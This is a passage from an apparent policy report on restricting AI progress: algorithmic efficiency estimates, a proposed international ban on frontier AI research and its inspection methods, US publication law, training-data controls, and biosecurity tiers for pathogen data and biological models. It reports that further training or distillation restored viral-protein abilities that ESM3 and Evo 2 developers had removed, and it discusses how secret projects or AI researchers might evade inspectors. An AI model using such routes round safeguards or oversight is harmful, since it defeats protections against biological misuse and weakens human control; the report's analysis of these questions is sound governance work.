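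The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it tracks word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes, including the move to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

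Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, the smaller improvements that came after 2017 helped about equally at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by a further 3.7, and everything else they counted by about 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total.

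The extrapolation is very long, because K2-Horizon has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained. The transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the difference between the two trends by 25 per cent in either direction. But nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so the true gap may be smaller. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

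*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in tests on small models of two sizes. Together, the improvements that the researchers expected to work at any scale cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The improvements they expected to depend on scale made the smaller models worse and only broke even on the larger ones. The paper concludes that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

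A researcher with eight H100s could get most of the benefit of the transformer, because those chips could reach the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about seven weeks. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers have gained little from better algorithms, but their estimate of perhaps a factor of 20 in total is for 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single H100 performs that much computation in under half a minute, so hardly any serious researcher is limited to that scale.

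The transformer took little computing power to discover. Google's researchers developed it on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. But the Chinchilla experiments would have taken eight H100s more than a year. A small group can thus find some of the most important ideas, but it may reject a good one because its benefit doesn't show up in small experiments.

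This makes chip controls and secrecy more useful together. A developer with many chips gains most from a leaked idea that depends on scale, and is also best able to discover such an idea independently. Chip controls make these ideas harder both to exploit and to discover. Barnett may well be right that China has enough hardware to keep finding new ideas, but China could still miss the few that matter most, or be slow to exploit them.

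### A proposed ban on AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, wants governments to restrict the search for insights itself. Its researchers think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China.

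The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that K2-Horizon exceeded, and would allow clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored data centres. Barnett's results suggest that a cluster half that size would still allow a lot of research. Scher and colleagues point out that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so without limits on research the treaty would have to cover ever smaller clusters. A sudden breakthrough might leave no time to adjust the compute limits.

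The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train them outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing such research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that governments do not currently want the treaty.

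It would be hard to decide which insights count as restricted. FlashAttention, for example, makes training cheaper for both medical and general-purpose models. The treaty leaves such decisions to an international body that could change the definitions as the field developed, so researchers' knowledge of what was legal might soon be out of date.

### Whether inspectors could detect banned research

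The proposal assumes that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models, got 2,708, and estimated that top AI companies employ about 5,000 such researchers. Several hundred of them may be critical. The head of one of Amazon's laboratories said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Tens of millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, but Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many matter.

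These figures are better estimates of how many people have the relevant experience than of how many could contribute ideas. Perhaps only a few hundred people can run the largest training jobs, but 7 of the 36 innovations Barnett examined, including FlashAttention, came from academic researchers, who would not appear on a list of company staff. A ban that lasted for decades would also have to cover students who became researchers after it began.

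It assumes too that inspectors could detect violations. Scher's 28 methods for checking compliance fall into four groups.

| Aimed at | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations |
| Known AI developers | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic checks of program code |
| Known chips | 5 | Checks that a training run uses no new methods |
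| The spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Limits on access to models that can do AI research |

Some of the methods are well established. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others are much weaker, such as lie detectors, which Scher includes while acknowledging that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

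Checking large training runs for new methods is one of the better ideas, because it doesn't require inspectors to find the original research. A group might develop a method secretly on eight chips, but it would need a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitored all the large data centres and knew which methods already existed, they would notice the new method when the group used it.

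The check fails if a government has a big data centre that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Inspectors also need to understand what they are reading, and a developer could try to disguise a new method as an old one. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort spent on leading AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. A cut that large seems plausible for companies and universities, which mostly obey the law and need funding, but a ban would affect a secret state programme much less.

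The first assumption also fails if AI systems learn to do the research. A secret project now needs both chips and human experts, who may talk to a journalist or turn down the job. With capable enough AI researchers, it would need only chips, and it could copy its researchers at will. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems on computers they know about.

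Scher suggests preventing anyone from building AI systems that can do AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, and keeping any that already exist from spreading. The K2 Team has already published training data that includes code, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that write code well. If a published model became good enough to do AI research, the treaty would have to rely almost entirely on finding chips. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years, so a ban would be much easier to police if it started soon.

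### American law on publishing research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers algorithms but not weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which an academic, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program without an arms-export licence. A district court treated the program as speech because cryptographers use such code to explain their ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that gives instructions only to a machine.

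A training algorithm is like Bernstein's program, because engineers write it, read it and discuss it. Weights are more like object code, because people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. On this view, the export controls that the United States placed on weights in January 2025 are easier to defend in court than controls on algorithms would have been. But the Bernstein decision doesn't bind other courts, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and a company's internal algorithms may get less protection than an academic's.

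An order that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative risk from AI would meet this test, even if the risk was extinction. The government would need hard evidence about the particular research it wanted to suppress.

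A licence requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend in court, provided it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. A ban on running certain experiments might also be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, because it restricts what people do with chips.

The precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" rule, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Only the *Progressive* case has directly tested the rule, which has survived partly because hardly anyone has challenged it.

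Legal secrecy would be much more disruptive for AI training methods than for bomb designs, because thousands of businesses use and improve training methods every day, while few need to know how to build a bomb. The government would also struggle to punish leaks, because a public trial can reveal more of the secret. And an American law could not stop DeepSeek from publishing the same method in China.

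The Constitution restrains the government rather than private employers, so OpenAI can keep its own methods secret without any of these difficulties.

### How insights meet the eight conditions

The first three columns of scores are for an American developer trying to keep its methods from a large Chinese developer. The last column is for an international ban on finding new methods.

| Condition | Idea | Recipe | Experience | Research ban |
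| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Few holders | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Slow copying | No | No | Partly | No |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separability | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible evasion | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Consent of holders | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Legal authority | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

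Secrecy scores much higher on separability than a research ban does, because a developer can sell a model's answers without revealing the algorithms behind them. Algorithmic ideas still rate only "partly" separable, because the product itself may show rivals what is possible, as o1 did.

Secrecy about methods makes little difference to a small group, which can download a finished model. It may delay a large rival developer by some months, or longer if the rival also lacks the chips for big experiments.

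Experience scores best because people acquire it mainly by working on large training runs, and a rival usually has to hire those people to get it. The simplest way to protect it is to make them want to stay. Governments have used the same approach with weapons scientists. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills elsewhere.

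## Training data

A developer with plenty of chips and good methods still needs training data. Four kinds of data go into AI models, and some are much easier to withhold than others.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Do copies circulate? | Can someone make a substitute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | Millions of websites, and anyone who has saved their pages | Yes, in free archives | Yes, from other pages or by having a model write it |
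| Private collections | Usually one firm, hospital or government | Sometimes, after sales, leaks or scraping | Often for general skills, rarely for particular facts |
| Purpose-made tasks and expert answers | AI developers and their contractors | Some, because a few developers publish theirs | Usually, by paying other experts or asking a model |
| Scientific measurements | The laboratory that made them, then public databases | Yes, once published | By repeating the experiment, or sometimes by having a model predict the result |

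### Public web text

Anyone can already download a large part of the web. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has been copying web pages since the late 2000s and gives its archives away. In 2024 Hugging Face turned them into FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as K2-Horizon trained on.

Removing part of this text would probably do little to limit a model's general ability. Models learn grammar, arithmetic and programming from millions of pages that largely repeat one another, so the remaining pages make up for the missing ones. Developers can also generate new text with a model, as the K2 Team did for much of its collection. But the models that generate this text learned from the web, so their output supplements web text without fully replacing it.

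Website owners have tried to restrict training data by asking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in one year such requests closed off at least 28 per cent of the most important sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Crawlers can ignore these requests, but the network company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers since July 2025.

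In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested how respecting these requests affects a model's performance. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the pages whose owners had objected, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. But models trained without the major publishers' pages did worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. Withholding text can therefore weaken a model in a narrow field if a few websites hold the best material.

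Copyright suits have mostly changed what developers pay. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books and scan those it had bought, but could not lawfully keep a library of pirated ones. By then Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Its settlement over the pirated copies required it to destroy those files but not to withdraw any model.

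Even a much stricter copyright ruling would leave developers with a lot of text. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it roughly matched Meta's first two Llama models of that size. Those Llama models were about two years old by then, and the larger training run on the Common Pile used only 2 trillion tokens, so a leading developer limited to such text might well fall behind. But an American ruling would not bind developers in China, or in Japan, where the law generally allows training on copyrighted works.

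### China's rule on sensitive data

China's draft export rules of October 2026 would restrict some models because of their training data. According to Akin, the draft would prohibit exporting large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, which covers matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. The Straits Times reports that China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

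The restriction applies even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then sends only the weights to a foreign customer. The restriction makes sense as a way to protect secrets, because models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

One exemption for important data covers data that is lawfully public. Another covers models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that it does not substantially improve research ability in the relevant core technology, that the company takes security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data. For K2-Horizon, 0.1 per cent would be 17 billion tokens, more than twice the length of the English Wikipedia. The percentage limit alone would allow a great deal of sensitive material, so protection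 depends mostly on the other conditions.

The authorities would also have trouble checking the percentage, because a weights file contains no list of the model's training data. They would have to rely on the developer's records. Outsiders could not check at all, because Chinese developers generally keep their training data private even when they publish weights, as ChinaTalk notes.

The draft is also unclear about whether prohibited models, which include those trained on core data, may be used over the internet. The exemption for such use covers restricted models, but the Commerce Ministry's explanation, reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部* (2026), does not mention prohibited ones.

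The rule may keep some Chinese secrets in China, but it would hardly limit general AI capability, because developers can leave out the sensitive records, train on public text and get a model that is nearly as capable.

### Private collections

A private collection usually has one holder, who can refuse to share it. Reddit, a discussion website, sells access to its posts, for which Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year. But volunteers archived years of older posts when access was free, and those archives still circulate. A developer that can't afford Reddit's price can also find informal conversation elsewhere.

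Withholding a hospital's medical records would do more to protect its patients than to stop a rival from training a model to read X-rays. Nobody outside the hospital can reconstruct a particular patient's history, and privacy law already restricts who may see it. But the model does not need any particular patient's scans, and another country's health service could supply similar scans of other people.

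### Purpose-made tasks and expert answers

A small amount of purpose-made data can greatly change a model. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, the model learned from example answers to about 13,000 requests. People preferred the finished model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters.

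In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small Llama model on them to follow instructions. This was an early case of using distillation to produce the kind of data that a company had paid people to write.

Developers now pay specialist firms for more difficult training data, such as a doctor's reasoning about a hard case or a programming task with an automatic test. They clearly think this data is worth protecting. When Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, one of these firms, in June 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale.

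Training tasks that a computer can grade are easy to replace. SWE-smith, an open project from 2025, used software to create 50,000 programming tasks from 128 public code repositories. Expert judgement is harder to automate, but a rival can hire other experts, such as doctors, or even the same ones. Keeping this data secret would probably delay a well-funded rival by a few months and make it spend some money.

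### Why pathogen data is the strongest case

Web text, however plentiful, cannot fully replace data from experiments that nobody has done. This matters most for biological design models, which learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, experts suspect that a shortage of data limits these models more than a shortage of computing power does.

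The best candidates for restriction are certain measurements of dangerous viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controls on them. It notes that at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls against AI misuse.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish a virus's genetic sequence from functional data, which describes what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. They expect functional data to matter more, because cells and bodies are so complicated that it is rarely possible to predict how a virus will behave from its sequence alone. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) similarly says that to design a new virus, a model would have to predict its structure, virulence and transmissibility, and it calls the whole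 task, from design to testing, challenging.

It is too late to withhold most existing sequences, because public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their records daily and researchers everywhere have downloaded copies. By contrast, few people have a new measurement until the laboratory that made it publishes it, and an outsider would need the virus, a secure laboratory and skilled staff to repeat the work. The proposed rules therefore apply only to newly created data.

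### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much they expect the data to help a model gain dangerous abilities. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels. Each level from BDL-2 up includes most of the security measures of the level below.

| Level | What falls in it | Access | Examples of added security |
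| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed | Logs of use, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people with accredited identities | Physical security keys, watermarks |
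| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses | A secure research environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | Variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Only after screening in advance | Facial recognition, a full record of where data came from |

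The secure environment at the top two levels controls access to the data. Researchers send their program to the data, it runs on isolated computers, and only checked results leave. English health researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. For AI training, the operator would also have to stop researchers from taking the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights would contain much of what the models had learned from it.

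Nobody has yet used such an environment for very large AI training runs, which would need a lot of secure computing. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. Some of the other measures are also unproven. Watermarks, for example, are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. The proposal requires confidential computing at BDL-3, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to reliably hide the data from researchers this way.

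An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a review committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal.

### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

Two developers have already left viral data out of their models. The American company EvolutionaryScale did this before publishing the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, its protein model. It removed 10.6 million sequences resembling those of viruses or of organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It then compared the model with a similar one trained on all the data.

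| Test | All data | With the exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows show how well the model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The viral score fell to about the level of a standard table of common mutations, which has no information about any particular family of proteins. The exclusions therefore removed nearly all of the model's useful knowledge of how viral proteins mutate, and barely reduced its performance elsewhere.

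The score in the third row, which rates predicted shapes from 0 to 1, fell much less, presumably because viral proteins fold by the same physical rules as other proteins, and the model could still learn those rules. The first score was also low even when the model was trained on all the data, and an older statistical method, which the exclusions did not affect, did better.

Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, led by the Arc Institute in California. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes. They checked the effect with perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

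perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to each correct letter)

Evo 2 had high perplexity on the viruses excluded from its training data, meaning it predicted their DNA sequences poorly. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct letters. Lower is better, and a model that guessed at random among the four letters of DNA would score 4. Evo 2's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses also did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although it was competitive with leading models on human and bacterial proteins.

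This is good evidence that Evo 2 performs poorly on these viruses. As evidence of how much the exclusion contributed, it is weaker than the ESM3 comparison, because Brixi and colleagues did not compare Evo 2 with a matching model trained on the viruses.

The two developers also excluded different viruses, since Evo 2's training data included viruses that infect bacteria and ESM3's did not. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers behind the BDL proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have to guess what to leave out because no expert-backed guidance exists.

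### How later training can restore an ability

Both models have public weights, so other people can train them further. Several of the researchers behind the BDL proposal tested Evo 2's exclusion by training the model on the kind of viral sequences its developers had left out. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting related sequences that were not in its training data, and at a practical prediction task. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding data slows or deters people who want to misuse a model, but does not block them.

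The result is a reason to restrict data at its source rather than rely on developers to exclude it from training. The model regained the missing ability only because the excluded data was public. If only a few approved laboratories had held the data, nobody else could have used it to retrain the model. Bloomfield and colleagues add that good control of such data would make it safer to publish biological models openly.

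However, a determined person may not need the same data. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports that a version of ESM3 became better at predicting mutations in viral proteins by learning from other protein models, even though its developers had removed viral sequences from its original training data. Another model can therefore sometimes substitute for missing data, but this result does not show that a model can replace measurements that no model has learned from.

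The BDL proposal depends on this last point, because restricting functional data would achieve little if models could work out how dangerous viruses behave from ordinary sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences how well viruses function, and that the levels would need revision if this worked broadly. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that all organisms share ancestors, so what a model learns from harmless species may carry over to pathogens. Nobody knows how much carries over, but more comparisons like the one for ESM3 would help to find out.

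### Objections to restricting pathogen data

The data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous also helps people fight disease. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a model that combined the sequences of past COVID-19 variants with data on how fast they spread and how well they evaded antibodies. Health officials can use predictions from such models to identify worrying variants early. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* reviews other uses of protein models in virology and surveillance.

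Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most data would stay open, that qualified scientists could still use the rest, and that the government should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They also think common data standards would help legitimate researchers, who often struggle with poorly organised data.

The exemption for outbreaks is sensible, but it may come too late. Surveillance is most valuable before anyone knows that an outbreak is significant, when a laboratory might still be waiting for permission. The BDL proposal reports that getting access to restricted human genetic data in the United States can take months. It proposes a guaranteed deadline, which would help only if the review committees had enough staff to meet it.

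The delay would be hardest to justify at BDL-1, where a newly collected bird flu sequence would need managed access even though anyone could download thousands of similar older ones. The case for restriction is much stronger at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where less data of the same kind is public.

Critics can also object that the boundaries are unclear. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules for relying on scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They accept that these definitions are preliminary, and the proposed board would have to replace them with a list of specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Such a list would be easier to follow, though it might not cover a new kind of measurement until the next revision.

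A third difficulty is that laboratories abroad can make and publish the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They are hopeful because no country benefits from the spread of such capabilities, and because countries agreed on how to share data in the Human Genome Project. But that agreement was to publish data, and the temptation to cheat is quite different when everyone has to withhold it.

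China's draft export rules are slightly encouraging. They would prohibit exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), so the Chinese government evidently considers some of this knowledge too dangerous to share. But a ban on exporting techniques would not prohibit publishing measurements.

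In response to the more general doubt that AI will ever make such data dangerous, Pannu points out that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI can do. She thinks it is worth preventing the worst case even without knowing when it might happen. This is a reasonable argument for narrow restrictions on new data, since nobody can impose them after publication, but it would be a poor argument for broad ones, which could impose large burdens without preventing any harm.

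### American policy since July 2026

The United States has no rule like the one Bloomfield and colleagues want. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, mainly ends federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. It contains no data levels and does not restrict datasets as such.

A few provisions come close. Scientists whose work might fall under the ban must submit a plan with safeguards, which can include cybersecurity and limits on sharing information. Federally funded institutions must not publicly release information that compromises national security. But purely computational research, including the development of biological models, remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

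The policy may still reduce the supply of the most hazardous data. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily would produce BDL-4 measurements, and a laboratory that loses its grant may never do the experiment. But laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want one set of rules for everyone. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, so American agencies cannot attach conditions on data to grants there.

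Other American efforts aim to make more data available to AI. Axios describes the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) lists a Senate bill that would set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. These efforts need not conflict with the BDL proposal, because an agency that is already labelling and organising datasets could label their hazards too. Adding the labels now would take much less work than adding them after the data has spread.

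### How training data meets the eight conditions

The first three columns of scores concern keeping data from a large foreign developer. The last two concern a small group that wants to adapt a published biological model.

| Condition | Web text | Private collections | Tasks and expert answers | Published virus sequences | New virus measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
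| Few holders | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Slow copying | No | No | No | No | No |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Separability | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible evasion | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Consent of holders | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Legal authority | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Every entry in the first row is "partly" because data is easy to store but hard to use. For example, training a leading language model takes many chips, and making a virus from its design takes a laboratory.

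New virus measurements are rated only "partly" for consent because scientists build their careers on publishing, and many journals require them to release their data. A funder or journal could remove much of the conflict between publishing and restricting access by giving full credit for data kept in a secure environment.

If the laboratories that make the most hazardous measurements keep them in such an environment, a small group that can't do the experiments itself won't have the data unless someone leaks it or publishes equivalent data. A government with its own virology laboratories can repeat the measurements, so withholding the data delays it by at most the time the experiments take.

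## Narrow biological design models compared with general-purpose language models

Withholding virus measurements limits what future biological design models can learn. Developers and governments can also restrict the finished models. These are usually much smaller and more specialised than language models, but only some are easier to restrict.

### What biological design models do

Biological design models work with sequences and structures instead of ordinary language. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and how it binds to other molecules. ESM3 can also propose the sequence of a new protein that should have a requested shape or function. Evo 2 predicts the effects of DNA mutations and can generate new DNA sequences.

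Anyone who can type a question can use a language model, which might give a novice knowledge that experts already have. To use a biological model, someone has to choose one that suits the task, prepare the input in the right format and interpret the output, which may be only a string of letters standing for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Most users are therefore researchers at universities and drug companies, and a biological model might help such experts design something new.

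Developers can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. For example, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist who wanted the shape of the same viral protein would enter the same amino acid sequence.

Many language models don't refuse reliably either. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 leading models on dangerous questions about biology, and the best and worst scores were more than 90 percentage points apart. A few models refused almost everything they should have, but most answered some of the questions. Models could refuse more reliably without blocking harmless biology, so a developer that hosts its model can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones fairly well.

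### Cheap training and expensive data

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including about 20 leading language models. Where training compute was known, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 GPU running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs 10¹⁷ operations in about four minutes.

Evo 2 is at the other extreme. By the approximation used earlier, training its largest version took:

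6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly as much as K2-Horizon's pre-training used. Leading language models use about 100 times as much as the largest biological models, according to Epoch AI.

To account for this difference, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. But GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good guide to a biological model's risk. A small model trained on the right virus measurements might be more dangerous than Evo 2 and still fall far below both thresholds.

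The data for a biological design model usually costs much more to produce than the model costs to train. GovAI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures it was trained on, took decades of experiments and about $12 billion to build. Because that collection is public, a small team can train a similar model without repeating the experiments.

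Many teams can do this. Universities produce the vast majority of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey, and few university laboratories have security staff like those who guard the weights at Anthropic or OpenAI. About 58 per cent of the models in the survey come with the code needed to run them, 46 per cent with their training data and 23 per cent with their weights. The figure for weights is surprisingly low for a field known for openness, but someone with the code, the data and enough chips can often train an equivalent model.

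### Few biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of the models in its survey, and most of the models with safeguards were language models. Of the leading language models, 95 per cent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of all the other models (about 17). Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard that its software reported, which rules out false reports but not missed safeguards.

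Some biological models, such as those that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, may not need safeguards, so a low percentage of models with safeguards is not alarming in itself. The figures for the most capable models are more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open source.

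Developers also rarely test biological models for danger before releasing them. Epoch AI found such tests for 2.3 per cent of the models in its survey, and about two-thirds of that 2.3 per cent were leading language models. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models before release, according to GovAI.

### NTI's framework for managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes four risk levels based on how useful a model would be for causing harm. It advises developers to consider a higher level if the model was trained on results from new experiments, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

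| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use a hosted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or DNA that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
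| 4, high | Learned from genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The rules for hosted versions are looser because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep any safeguards in place. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the hardware or programming skill to run the model themselves.

This framework defines a legitimate user as someone who belongs to an institution or group with a genuine interest in biological models. The host checks the person's email address or phone number and looks for evidence of the affiliation. If access also requires a reason, the host might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and then look for publications or an employer in a relevant field. For downloads at the highest level, the host also checks the project, for example through grant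 documents or a colleague who knows the work.

These checks resemble those that DNA manufacturers already make, but are less strict. For risky orders, manufacturers often also ask for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

Carter and Butchello recognise that such checks favour people at rich, established institutions, and several experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria for scientists elsewhere. One expert also warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts.

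Academic promotion criteria are another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees have only recently begun to reward open-source software, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. A laboratory would also have to pay for hosting long after the grant that produced the model had run out. NTI proposes that funders provide free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the framework, which would address the cost but not the lack of credit toward promotion.

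The framework is weakest where it allows downloads. Someone who downloads a level 4 model has a copy, as the researchers approved for Meta's LLaMA did, and only a licence forbids them from sharing it. Carter and Butchello mention the safer option of letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents copying.

### AlphaFold 3 and other restricted releases

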